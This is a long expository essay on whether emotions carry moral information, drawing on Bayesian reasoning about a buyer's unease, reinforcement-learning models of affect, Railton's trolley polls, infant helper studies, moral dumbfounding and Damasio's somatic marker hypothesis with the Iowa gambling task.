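# Emotions as Carriers of Moral Information

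## What does it mean for an emotion to carry moral information?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what emotions contribute to moral judgment. Some hold that feelings such as sympathy, guilt, unease and outrage let people detect facts about harm and trust, including facts they could not put into words. Others hold that feelings mostly add error, so people judge better when they set their feelings aside. The dispute belongs to moral epistemology, the study of how people can know that something is right or wrong, and both sides now draw on experiments in psychology and neuroscience.

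Suppose a buyer feels uneasy about a seller even though the price is fair, the contract is in order and his references check out. The feeling may come from something small, such as his hurrying past a question about delivery dates, but she can't say what is wrong with the deal. She can put the feeling down to nerves and sign, or she can treat it as evidence that he will cheat her. Which response makes sense depends on whether unease like hers occurs more often before betrayals than before honest deals.

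### Affect, emotion and their causes

Affect is the general word for feeling states, including emotions, moods and gut reactions. Valence is how positive or negative a state is, which for a feeling means how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Emotion is harder to define. Ordinary speakers agree only on the central cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat fear as a better example of an emotion than awe and disagree about whether boredom is one.

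Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, analyses a central case of emotion in which a huge dog leaps at a walker on a lonely mountain lane. The walker sees and hears the dog and appraises it as a threat. His heart pounds, his eyes widen, he feels a pang, his attention locks on to the animal, and he has an urge to run or strike back. Theorists disagree about which of these elements an emotion must have. It is enough here to follow Döring (2007), who in *Seeing What to Do* defines an emotion as a conscious episode with a certain feeling and a certain kind of content, meaning that it is about something and presents that thing in a certain light. Fear presents the dog as dangerous, and the buyer's unease presents the seller as someone to be wary of. Moods, on the usual account, lack such content, since a person can be gloomy about nothing in particular.

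Feelings also differ in where they come from. Integral affect comes from the thing being judged, while incidental affect comes from something else, such as the weather or a bad smell, but may still influence the judgment. The psychologist David Pizarro, whose worries about emotion Mackenzie discusses in *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency*, cites research in which people who had just found a dime became more willing to help others, though the dime had no bearing on whether anyone needed help. The buyer's feeling is hard to interpret for the same reason, because a stuffy room and a shifty seller can cause much the same tightness in the stomach.

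### The arithmetic of unease

A feeling carries moral information if its presence or absence changes the probability of a moral fact about the case, such as harm or betrayal. If M is the moral fact and E is the feeling, this means that P(M | E) differs from P(M). This condition is weak enough that a buyer's unease about a contract would meet it even if the unease were only a reaction to a suspicious clause. A buyer who had already read the clause and allowed for it would learn nothing more from the unease. A feeling matters most when it still changes the probability after the buyer has taken the stated reasons, F, into account, so that P(M | E, F) differs from P(M | F).

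In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deals that look alike on the stated facts, 10% end in betrayal. Buyers feel uneasy in 60% of the deals that end in betrayal and in 15% of the honest ones.

| | Betrayal | Honest | Total | Share ending in betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unease | 60 | 135 | 195 | about 31% |
| No unease | 40 | 765 | 805 | about 5% |
| All deals | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Unease raises the probability of betrayal from 10% to about 31%, and its absence lowers the probability to about 5%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds of betrayal by the ratio between the two rates of unease, which is 60 to 15, or 4. Odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 4 to 9. The prior odds matter as much as the ratio. Among sellers who cheat in one deal in a hundred, the same unease would raise the probability to only about 4%.

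A buyer's unease carries information about the risk that the seller will cheat her, even though she would be wrong in 135 cases out of 195 if she always concluded from it that the seller would. It supports a revised estimate of that risk, which can change what she ought to do. A phone call to one of the seller's former customers may well be worth making if the risk is 31%, but hardly worth it at 5%. She also doesn't need to know what caused the feeling. Deonna and Teroni (2025) point out in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* that fear may respond to subtle cues of threat that the frightened person would find hard to articulate, and the buyer's past dealings may have taught her to feel uneasy at such cues without her noticing.

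The information disappears if the two rates are equal. Someone who feels uneasy in 60% of all deals, honest or not, learns nothing from the feeling, however strong it is. Incidental affect brings the rates closer together. Suppose that in four meetings out of ten, a bad smell in the room makes the buyer uneasy whoever she is dealing with. She now feels uneasy in 76% of the deals that end in betrayal and in 49% of the honest ones. Unease then raises the probability of betrayal only to about 15%, so most of the information is lost.

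Betrayal is a convenient example because later events settle whether it happened. Other moral questions are harder to settle, and philosophers disagree about how far values depend on the valuer's feelings. Deonna and Teroni contrast a parent's pride at a daughter's graduation with a reader's indignation at a newspaper report of a father who beat his toddler. The pride is fitting only because the parent is attached to the daughter, whereas the indignation would be fitting whatever the reader cared about. Saying that an emotion carries information presupposes a fact that the emotion does not create, so the description fits betrayal and the beating more easily than it fits the pride.

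### Emotion as noise

The opposing view is ancient. The Stoics, a school of Greek and Roman philosophers, held that a wise person would be free of passion, and Immanuel Kant approved. "Affect makes us more or less blind," he wrote, in a passage that Deonna and Teroni quote. (Kant used "affect" more narrowly than we do now, to mean a surge of feeling that leaves no room for reflection.) More recent critics similarly complain that a frightened person sees threats everywhere, overlooks evidence that would calm the fear, reacts before thinking, and may freeze.

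Deonna and Teroni reply that each of these vices has a useful counterpart. Bias may be alertness to real threats, and blindness may be a selective focus on what is urgent. The reply is fair, but the same disposition can be described as alertness or as bias, so redescribing it doesn't settle which it is. To settle that, one has to know how often the feeling occurs when there is a threat and how often it occurs when there is none, which are the 60% and the 15% in the deal.

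Pizarro has two worries besides the dime. The first is that emotions are partial, while moral principles are supposed to be impartial. People feel more compassion for those who are close to them or like them than for distant strangers. The second is that emotions seem to arise without people choosing them, which is hard to reconcile with acting on reasons. Mackenzie finds the same concerns behind Kant's position and corrects a common misreading of it. Kant allowed that compassion might move people to do what morality requires, but he denied that an action has genuine moral standing unless a rational, universal principle guides and motivates it. This claim is about motives, so it is compatible with unease being a good predictor of betrayal.

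On Mackenzie's account, Aristotle and David Hume took a middle position. They thought that emotions alert people to what matters in a situation, but knew that emotions also distort judgment. Hume compared correcting moral feelings to allowing for familiar optical illusions, which people do while still relying on their sight.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who has called moral emotions "blunt biological instruments", is the best-known living critic. Kauppinen (2012) lays out Greene's argument in *Moral Intuition in Philosophy and Psychology*. Many people judge it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Greene holds that this judgment comes from a quick emotional reaction to the agent's use of personal force, which has no moral importance. He argues that a reaction to an irrelevant feature cannot justify a belief,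 so moral theories that rest on such intuitions lose their support, unlike the view that only consequences count.

Kauppinen makes several replies. Some opponents of consequentialism, notably certain Kantians, do not rely on intuitions about cases at all. The reasoning that favours pushing the man also needs premises, such as that it is better to save more people than fewer, and this looks like an intuition too. Most relevantly, nobody has shown that all moral emotions respond to irrelevant features. People feel resentment when someone uses them as a mere means to his own ends, and being used in this way plausibly matters morally. If resentment is more likely after such treatment than after innocent conduct, it carries information about that treatment, even if emotional responses to the footbridge case are triggered by irrelevant features.

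Kauppinen also reports a broader complaint from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. He argues that partiality, emotion and the framing of a question distort moral appearances so often, and people disagree about them so widely, that nobody is justified in trusting them without further confirmation. The buyer can accept this, since a 31% risk is a good reason to look for confirmation.

Emotion is too varied to be called simply reliable or unreliable as a basis for moral judgment. In *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018) trace the division between cool reason and distorting emotion back to Plato and Kant, and argue that a judgment's reliability depends on the particular psychological process behind it. Activity in the amygdala, a brain structure with a role in emotional learning and attention, may contribute to a reliable process when it helps a person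 to represent abhorrent behaviour as bad, and to an unreliable one when it feeds hostility towards outsiders. To discredit a moral judgment, a critic therefore has to show which process produced it, and not only that emotion played a part.

### Causes, constituents and evidence

People who argue about emotion and morality often confuse three claims: that emotions cause moral judgments, that moral judgments consist of emotions, and that emotions are evidence about moral matters. Any one of these could be true while another is false.

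The psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the leading defender of the causal claim. On his account, a moral judgment typically appears suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad attached and no awareness of any steps that led to it, and people mostly reason afterwards, to defend it. Someone could accept this and still think the feelings worthless as evidence, and Greene comes close to doing so for one large class of judgments. A feeling could also serve as evidence even if the final judgment came from a calculation. For example, a buyer might write "uneasy" in a notebook after each meeting and leave a statistician to combine the entries with the rest of the file.

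The claim that moral judgments consist of emotions is a form of sentimentalism, which Mackenzie defines as the view that specific emotional responses essentially constitute certain evaluative concepts, including moral ones. This is hard to reconcile with the evidential claim. If the buyer's judgment that the seller is treacherous were her unease, citing the unease would only restate the judgment, not support it. Kauppinen avoids the difficulty by identifying emotions with moral appearances and keeping belief separate. Anger at an unfaithful husband makes his conduct look wrong, but the angry person can still ask whether to believe that it is. Kauppinen argues that such appearances give a belief some initial credibility when they come from impartial sympathy with everyone the action affects. The question of whether feelings carry moral information concerns only the evidential claim.

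### Perceptions of value or stand-ins for reasons

Philosophers who accept that emotions have some evidential role disagree about what it is. According to the perceptual theory, an emotion is an experience of value in much the way that seeing is an experience of colour. Tappolet defends the theory by comparing emotions with sensory experiences. Both are conscious, arise automatically, and respond to how things are in the world. Both can be correct or incorrect, and both can persist against a person's better judgment. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and a zoo visitor may still fear a tiger she knows is behind bars. Both vary by degrees, as a furious bull merits more fear than a mildly irritated cow. Neither requires the matching concept, so a child can be afraid without the concept of the fearsome. Tappolet concludes that an emotion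 gives the corresponding value judgment prima facie justification, which holds unless something defeats it.

Döring reaches a similar position from the theory of action. Someone sees an adult harshly punish a toddler for accidentally dropping his ice cream, becomes indignant, and steps in to protest. The indignation makes sense of the protest only if it contains the information that the punishment is unjust. Döring calls emotions of this kind affective perceptions. They represent the world as being a certain way and support judgments without inference, just as seeing a cat on a mat supports the belief that the cat is there.

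Michael Brady denies that emotions support judgments in this way. Monteleone's review of his 2013 book, *Emotional Insight*, explains that Brady sees an emotion as a process that unfolds in time. A fast and fairly indiscriminate appraisal first draws a person's attention to an object. The emotion then keeps it there, and the person starts to look for reasons that would show whether the appraisal was right. Someone who is afraid of a lion, for example, notices its claws and teeth. These are evidence that the lion is dangerous, and once she has noticed them, her fear gives her no further reason to believe that it is. Emotions, in Brady's words, are "useful stand-ins or surrogates for genuine reasons". Deonna and Teroni compare an emotion on this view to a messenger who delivers the news with whatever evidence the senders had, but adds none of her own.

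The main argument for Brady's view is that people can always ask for reasons for an emotion. "Because I admire her" is a poor answer when someone asks why Sarah is admirable, whereas "because I can see it" is normally a good answer when someone asks how you know that a poppy is blue. *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* rejects both this argument and the related one that emotions would justify themselves if they could serve as reasons for beliefs about value. For example, if fear were a reason to believe in a danger, and the danger were in turn a reason for fear, the fear would justify itself.

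Tappolet replies that people naturally ask for reasons because values depend on ordinary features of things, such as the sharp teeth and short temper that make a dog fearsome. Asking about those features does not remove the modest, defeasible support that the emotion provides. She adds that an emotion can represent things correctly even when the person does not know whether it is justified, just as a belief can be true without anyone knowing whether it is justified.

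Other critics question whether emotions justify beliefs. In *Against Emotional Dogmatism*, Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016) deny that an emotion gives immediate justification for a belief about value, because emotional awareness gets its objects from other experiences, such as perception, memory or imagination. Harrison (2021) argues in *Affective justification* that even a reliable emotion may fail to justify a belief. The argument resembles a familiar one in epistemology about a clairvoyant whose hunches always come true. If she has no reason to think that they do, she seems to have no right to believe them. Similarly, a buyer who has never checked her unease against how her deals turned out may have a feeling that carries information she is not yet entitled to use.

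We can apply the definition of moral information without settling this dispute. Brady's claim concerns a person who already has the genuine reasons. If the buyer knew that the seller was hiding debts and had cheated his last two customers, her unease might well add nothing. But she has only the stated facts, and relative to those the feeling still raises the probability from 10% to 31%. Brady comes close to conceding this when he describes emotions as useful stand-ins, since a feeling that occurred equally often with and without the underlying reasons could not usefully stand in for them. The two sides mainly disagree about what she should do next. Tappolet holds that the unease already lends some support to the belief that the seller is untrustworthy, while Brady holds that it is valuable mainly because it prompts inquiry.

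Monteleone objects that emotions often bias that inquiry towards whatever would justify them. A dangerous driver gets angry when another driver honks at him, and the anger serves to shift the blame. An uneasy buyer who combs through the contract will probably find something to dislike, and she should give it less weight than if she had found it in a calm first reading.

There is also reason to doubt that a list of facts could easily replace the feeling. Deonna and Teroni observe that offences can be as physically different as stepping on someone's foot, reading her private email and keeping her waiting for an hour. Someone who gets angry at such varied intrusions, but would not have been angry had they been accidents, is responding to offence as such, even if she has never formed a judgment about it. On one view they discuss, the emotion groups such cases together and guides the use of the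 concept of offence. The cues of bad faith in a negotiation may be just as varied. If so, a buyer without the feeling might know every relevant fact and still not see that these facts indicate bad faith.

Whether this is true matters for affect-free trackers, which are systems that predict or issue moral verdicts without having feelings. A scoring formula that flags risky contracts is a simple example, and a language model would be another if it feels nothing.

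Such a system might still benefit from people's emotions through secondhand inheritance, which means learning what emotions taught other people by reading what they wrote. For example, a reader who has never been cheated could learn from many accounts of fraud which small signs had made the victims uneasy. It is a separate question how much of the rise from 10% to 31% remains when a feeling is only reported in writing.

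## How can feelings store what experience has taught?

A buyer's unease can distinguish dishonest sellers from honest ones only if something has made it sensitive to the difference. Evolution may account for some of that sensitivity. Greene (2017) points out in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that an animal with an innate fear of its predators benefits from its ancestors' experience. But people have no innate fear of sellers who hurry past questions about delivery dates. Such a specific feeling more likely comes from affective learning, in which experience changes how good or bad a kind of situation, person or action feels.

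### Learning from prediction errors

The standard model of this process comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn by trial and error. The learner has a value function, which is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a given situation. After each outcome it compares how good the outcome was with how good it expected the outcome to be. The difference is the prediction error, and the learner adds a fraction of it to the old estimate:

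new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single outcome moves the estimate. Suppose a buyer has no feelings either way about charming, evasive sellers, so the value of trusting one starts at 0. Three of them then cheat her in a row. If each betrayal counts as −1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the value changes as follows.

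| Betrayal | Old value | Prediction error | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Second | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| Third | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.128 | −0.488 |

Each betrayal is as bad as the one before, but it surprises her less, so she learns less from it. If every such seller cheated her, the value would level off near −1. If 31% of them cheated her and honest deals counted as 0, it would eventually fluctuate around −0.31, where the downward and upward corrections balance. The strength of her feeling could then reflect a probability she has never calculated.

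The rule keeps a single number and discards the episodes that produced it, so −0.488 does not show how many sellers cheated her or what they did. She may also remember the deals, but if she has forgotten them, or never noticed what the cheats had in common, she will feel wary without being able to say why. The rule also gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones. Three honest deals in a row would raise the value from −0.488 to about −0.25. This helps her keep up with a changing market, but it also means a lucky streak can weaken a justified suspicion.

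So far this account describes only a number, and the idea that people experience that number as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling is a further hypothesis. There is some evidence for the underlying learning process. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, cites evidence that the brain produces prediction-error signals for social values such as trustworthiness, as well as for food and money. He also cites recordings from monkeys and other foraging mammals in which single neurons track the size of a reward separately from its risk. These findings make it plausible that the brain learns about trust in roughly this way, but they don't show that any particular pang of unease comes from such learning.

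### How a warning moves earlier

A bad feeling that arrives only when the seller has the money is of little use. In temporal-difference learning, a learner also learns from changes in its own expectations before the final outcome arrives. The prediction error becomes:

prediction error = reward now + discount × value of the next situation − value of the current situation

The discount is a number slightly below 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. Suppose the buyer hears a hurried answer about delivery dates one step before she has to trust the seller. Nothing bad happens at that moment, so the reward is 0, and the value of the hurried answer also starts at 0. But the answer leads to a situation with a value of −0.488. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0.9 × −0.488, or about −0.44. At a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the hurried answer falls to about −0.09. The next one will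 make her slightly uneasy, although a hurried answer has never itself harmed her.

If the value of trusting such sellers stayed the same, repetition would lower the value of the hurried answer towards −0.44. That would in turn change the value of whatever usually came before it, so a vague reply to her first email might end up at about −0.40.

The same process also attaches value to coincidental features. If the three cheats happened to share an accent, the accent would acquire a bad value as easily as the hurried answer did. Only honest deals with people who have that accent would correct the mistake, and a buyer who avoids all of those people will never make such deals.

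### The rat and its maze

Greene uses a rat in a maze to explain two ways of learning what to do. In one, model-free learning, the rat attaches value directly to actions that have led to rewards. If it happens to turn right out of a red room and finds cheese, it feels an urge to turn right the next time it is there. Reaching the red room then becomes rewarding in itself, and if the rat got there by turning left out of a blue room, it comes to feel good about turning left in the blue room. The rat can get through the whole maze by following one such urge after another, without any idea of where it is going.

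In model-based learning, the rat explores the maze and builds an internal map that includes the location of the cheese. It then uses the map to work out a route. This takes more memory and computation and leaves more room for error, but if someone moves the cheese or blocks a passage, the rat can quickly choose another route. A rat that relies on its urges may have to learn the maze all over again.

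Experimenters can tell the two apart by making a reward worthless. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in eating, then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat still presses it, because the value is attached to pressing the lever rather than to the food. Railton's human equivalent is a man who flips the light switch at the top of the cellar stairs even though he is on his way down to replace the dead bulb.

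Moral feelings can work this way. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and his colleagues found that people are averse to hitting a man's trouser leg with a hammer even when they know there is only a plastic pipe inside. They also dislike pulling the trigger of a fake gun pointed at the experimenter's face. Cushman explains the footbridge case the same way. Experience has given violent shoving a strongly negative value, and the thought of pushing the man brings that value to mind, even though this push would save five people.

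If all moral feelings were model-free, they would be useful in familiar situations but unresponsive to new facts. The buyer would stay uneasy about a hurried answer even after learning that a fire alarm had gone off while the seller was talking. Railton thinks many intuitions draw on models instead. A rat at rest reactivates parts of its map, tracing paths that include short cuts it has never taken. When it reaches an important junction, activity in the map spreads down each path ahead before the rat chooses. Rats presumably don't reason explicitly, so an animal can apparently use a model to assess an untried option without deliberating. Greene allows that some moral intuitions may come from unconscious models, but doubts that this makes them much more flexible.

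### Railton's case for moral intuition

In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argues that the affective system is a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed responses to situations. His main illustration, which Greene summarises, is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented overwhelming evidence to the jury but senses that she isn't reaching them. The feeling grows until she drops her usual detached and meticulous manner, which the jurors have found cold and condescending, and speaks from the heart. She wins. The case is invented, so it illustrates Railton's view without being evidence about real lawyers. The lawyer's feeling draws on years of experience with people, and it can't simply be a product of habit, because it leads her to break one.

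Moral learning also requires a person to register harm to others. Railton draws on Hume, who thought that sympathy lets people simulate being in another position, whether someone else's or their own in the future. In the update rule, sympathy lets another person's suffering count as a bad outcome for the learner. Brain imaging gives this some support, since receiving a mild shock, imagining one and watching someone else receive one all activate similar, though not identical, parts of the affective system. The overlap mainly concerns how unpleasant the pain is, rather than where it is or what kind of sensation it is.

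Railton thinks that people run such simulations when they consider moral dilemmas, and that the resulting feelings contain information about the kind of person who would perform an act. He tested the idea informally by polling students in his introductory ethics classes. In one case, Beckon, a bystander can stop the trolley by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step in front of it and die. In another, Wave, the bystander can wave five workers out of the trolley's path, but a sixth man will see the gesture, step onto the track and die. The gestures are almost the same and neither involves any force, yet 58% of the students said the bystander should not beckon, while 87% said he should wave. The result for Beckon was close to that for pushing the man off the footbridge, which 59% would not do. This counts against Greene's earlier suggestion that people are reacting to personal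 force.

Railton then asked how the students would feel about a friend who had done these things. For both pushing and beckoning, almost four in five said they would trust the friend less, and nobody said they would trust the friend more. About four in ten had said that pushing or beckoning was the right thing to do, so the distrust was not just disapproval of the act. For waving, most said their trust would not change.

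These were classroom polls of about 30 to 45 students, who saw one another's answers as they went along, so the exact figures mean little. But Railton also cites experiments in which people who were more willing to push the man scored higher on measures of psychopathy. If that is right, horror at the push is evidence that anyone who would willingly do it is callous. It does not follow that pushing is wrong, and Railton doesn't say it is. By the end of one term, 56% of his students thought they should push.

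### Do infants evaluate helpers and hinderers?

Railton holds that this kind of learning starts very early and does not need an innate moral faculty. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment that Kiley Hamlin and her colleagues published in 2007. Infants watched a wooden character try and fail to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it to the top, and a third pushed it back down. Given a choice between these two, most infants reached for the helper. Railton also cites a finding that eight-month-olds prefer a puppet that hinders a hinderer to one that helps it, which suggests that they are not just drawn to friendly behaviour.

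The hill experiment has not replicated well. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone used animated videos and had detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. For a much larger test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and analysed the results of 567. Just over 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition in which the characters pushed an inanimate object, about 56% chose the one that pushed it up, which was not reliably different from chance either.

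Hamlin argued in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that infants' preference for the helper depends on details such as the climber's eyes, which have to point uphill so that it seems to want to reach the top. Infants have also preferred helpers in other set-ups, such as one in which a puppet drops a ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. However, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that although infants looked more at helpers, they did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises the possibility that infants take helping as a sign that two individuals are close, and not that the helper is nice in general.

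The claim that infants judge character in their first year is therefore much weaker than it looked when Railton wrote. His wider account is less affected, because if the preference for helpers appears only later, that is a bigger problem for the view that it is innate than for the view that children learn it.

### Why feelings can depart from community norms

Railton has better evidence from older children. By the age of three or four, children in many cultures distinguish moral transgressions from breaches of social rules and treat the moral ones as more serious. They resist hurting someone even if an adult in authority makes a rule that allows it. Few parents can have trained their children to distinguish morality from what parents demand. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat. These children are more likely to mention the suffering of animals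 than children raised in vegetarian families.

The update rule suggests how this could happen. If praise and blame from adults were the only outcomes that counted for a child, her feelings would come to match the norms of the people around her. But a practice they all approve of can still acquire a bad value if the pain of other creatures counts too. The young vegetarians fit this explanation, although some may have picked up the idea from a friend or a book.

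Learning of this kind can also reproduce a community's prejudices, since it depends on the quality of the experience behind it. Railton notes that implicit bias is not fully in place until about the age of six and tends to favour high-status groups. Children from stigmatised groups often absorb the same negative stereotypes as everyone else. He thinks different experience can undo such learning, and points to how rapidly attitudes towards gay people changed once many of them began to live openly and others realised they already had gay colleagues and friends.

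### Moral intuitions as social expertise

The philosopher James Woodward and the neuroscientist John Allman (2008) take a similar view in *Moral intuition*. They propose that moral intuitions belong to a larger set of social intuitions, shaped by learning, that guide people through complex and fast-changing dealings with others. On this view there is no special moral sense. The brain areas that are active when people have moral intuitions also help them to read other people's emotions and decide what to do when they don't know how others will behave.

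Their companion paper, *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (2008), compares moral intuition with the judgment of an expert nurse. A novice was looking after a premature baby who seemed stable, though a little lethargic and slightly cooler than before. An experienced colleague thought the baby "just looked funny", noticed her mottled skin and rounded belly, and told the doctor the baby was in serious trouble. The baby was developing sepsis, an infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment. The novice had noticed several signs but had not connected them. The expert could connect them because she had seen many babies, formed a view of each one, and found out from tests whether she was right.

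Allman and Woodward argue that social life poses similar problems. A person has to combine many small cues about what others want, believe and feel, but people who deliberate consciously tend to concentrate on a few of them. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but offers to release nineteen if a traveller called Jim kills the other one. Philosophers usually stipulate that the captain will keep his word. In real life, Jim would have good reason to doubt the promises of a man prepared to murder twenty people, and to wonder why the captain wants to involve him. His reluctance to kill might reflect these doubts even if he never put them into words.

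Moral learning is likely to have weaker feedback than the nurse's learning did. Her tests came back within days, whereas someone who humiliates a colleague may never find out. Allman and Woodward accept that many intuitions reflect bias or misinformation. They give more weight to intuitions formed through experience of similar events, and so would trust a torture victim's intuitions about torture over those of an official with no experience of it. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* objects to both their argument and Railton's that sophisticated learning is not enough, and that philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give some reason to trust it. Greene objects that people may have learned from the wrong cases or the wrong feedback.

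### The siblings and moral dumbfounding

The best-known test of these ideas is a story by Jonathan Haidt. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together, decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Most people say this was wrong. When asked why, they mention birth defects or emotional damage, and when an interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, many stick to their verdict while admitting they can't defend it. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He suggests that people have an evolved disgust at incest, which once protected them from inbreeding and persists even when that danger is absent.

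Railton replies with a story in which another brother and sister, Janet and Matt, play Russian roulette on holiday. Nobody gets hurt, they enjoy it, and it brings them closer. The choice was still clearly reckless, even though it turned out well. Julie and Mark also risked serious harm to themselves and their relationship, and Railton thinks people's discomfort with their story is a response to this risk, even when they can't explain it. Learned values would work this way, since they reflect how an act tends to turn out, and a single lucky case hardly changes them.

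In *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, Kronqvist and Elgabsi criticise Haidt on different grounds. They argue that his description of the story and of people's reactions assumes a substantial view of what moral reasoning is. Someone who says "but they're brother and sister" may think she has given a reason, even if the interviewer doesn't count it as one.

In later experiments, reported in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found that participants tended not to accept that the siblings' act was harmless. When the researchers excluded everyone who thought the act might cause harm, or who held that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, hardly anyone was left who condemned it without a reason. These results fit Railton's reply well.

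Other researchers still find dumbfounding. In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann, Igou and colleagues gave people several such stories. In 16% to 20% of responses to their later computer-based tasks, people condemned the act while admitting they had no reason. *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020), by McHugh and colleagues, then challenged how Royzman's team had excluded participants, because agreeing with a reason that a researcher offers doesn't show that the judgment rests on it. Few participants mentioned harm unprompted, agreed that it mattered and also applied the same standard to other cases. When McHugh's team excluded only those whose answers gave better evidence that they were relying on a reason, dumbfounding reappeared.

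Railton expects people to have learned more than they can say, so dumbfounding does not refute him. But the inconsistency that McHugh and colleagues found is a problem for him, because people who were responding to risk in the siblings' case should also object to comparable risks elsewhere. Railton must also explain where the feeling comes from. Hardly anyone has seen how sex between siblings turns out, so people cannot have learned its value the way the buyer learned about evasive sellers. They might have worked it out by imagining the consequences, as Railton supposes, but they might also have picked up the disgust of their parents and peers. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to test whether the feeling weakens when people come to believe that the risk is small.

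## Do bodily feelings guide choices before people know why?

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that learned values affect decisions through somatic markers, which are bodily feelings that people come to associate with an option through experience. These feelings steer them toward or away from that option. On his account, a buyer who has lost money to evasive sellers feels her stomach tighten when she is about to sign a deal with another one, and she hesitates.

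A tight stomach gives a buyer no new information if she has already worked out that the seller is hiding something, so the timing of the feeling matters. In the 1990s, Damasio's laboratory in Iowa ran a card game in which players' feelings seemed to come before their understanding, and researchers have argued about the result ever since.

### From experience to a bodily signal

When a seller cheats a buyer, the buyer's heart races and her muscles tense. Damasio hypothesizes that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, links this bodily state with the kind of deal that led to it. On his account, when she later considers a similar deal, the link brings back something like the same state, and feeling it serves as a warning.

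The amygdala matters most when the trigger for a bodily reaction is physically present. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sweating the small stuff* that seeing a snake sets off a bodily reaction automatically through the amygdala, while remembering one sets off a reaction through a wider network that also includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

The body doesn't always have to react. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, distinguish a "body loop", in which the heart, gut and muscles change and the brain registers the change, from an "as-if loop", in which the brain simulates the expected change. Simulation is faster, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone whose skin and heartbeat show no reaction might still have a simulated marker.

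Markers are meant to assist reasoning, not replace it. They quickly rule out bad options so that a person can weigh the few that look promising. This should help most in complex and uncertain situations, where nobody could calculate every consequence. Damasio accepts that emotions can also wreck a decision and that a marker can influence people who are unaware of it.

### Elliot

The idea came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Damasio writes that such people may be intelligent, creative and successful before the damage. Afterwards their intellect is largely intact, but their personal and social decisions are disastrous.

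His best-known patient is a man he calls Elliot, who lost much of this region because of a brain tumour. At work, Elliot would carry out one step of a task in needless detail and lose sight of the task's purpose. He ignored repeated advice and lost his job, then others. Against his friends' warnings, he went into business with a disreputable partner, invested all his savings and went bankrupt. His marriage ended in divorce, as did a brief second marriage to a woman his family and friends disapproved of.

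Nothing in Elliot's psychological test results explained this. His IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, attention, language and arithmetic were sound. He did well on a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the rule partway through, which most patients with frontal lobe damage find difficult. He could make sensible estimates of things he had no way of knowing, such as the number of giraffes in New York City. His results on a standard personality test were also normal.

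Damasio eventually noticed that Elliot showed no distress when describing the collapse of his life. Damasio seemed more upset hearing the story than Elliot had been living through it. After looking at pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, Elliot said that he no longer reacted to subjects that had once stirred strong emotions in him. Damasio summed up Elliot's condition as "to know but not to feel".

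Damasio suspected that Elliot's loss of feeling had caused his bad decisions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a similar case to suggest that emotions work like a value function. But a single patient can't establish the causal claim, because damage to one brain area may impair two largely unrelated abilities. The Iowa researchers also needed a laboratory task that Elliot would fail.

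### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, who worked with Damasio, devised a card game with their colleagues. A participant receives $2,000 in play money and picks cards, one at a time, from four decks that look identical. Every card earns some money, but some also carry a penalty. The game ends after 100 cards, though participants don't know this. The researchers tell them only that some decks are worse than others and that they should avoid the worst ones.

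| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card but lose money over time. The researchers thought participants could not track the exact gains and losses, so they would have to rely on feeling.

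In the first experiment, published in 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. Elliot played several times and never improved. Two years later the team measured skin conductance responses, which are brief changes, caused by sweating, in how well the skin conducts electricity. Twelve healthy people and seven patients all responded after wins and penalties. Only the healthy people also began to respond before they picked a card, and they responded more strongly when about to pick from A or B.

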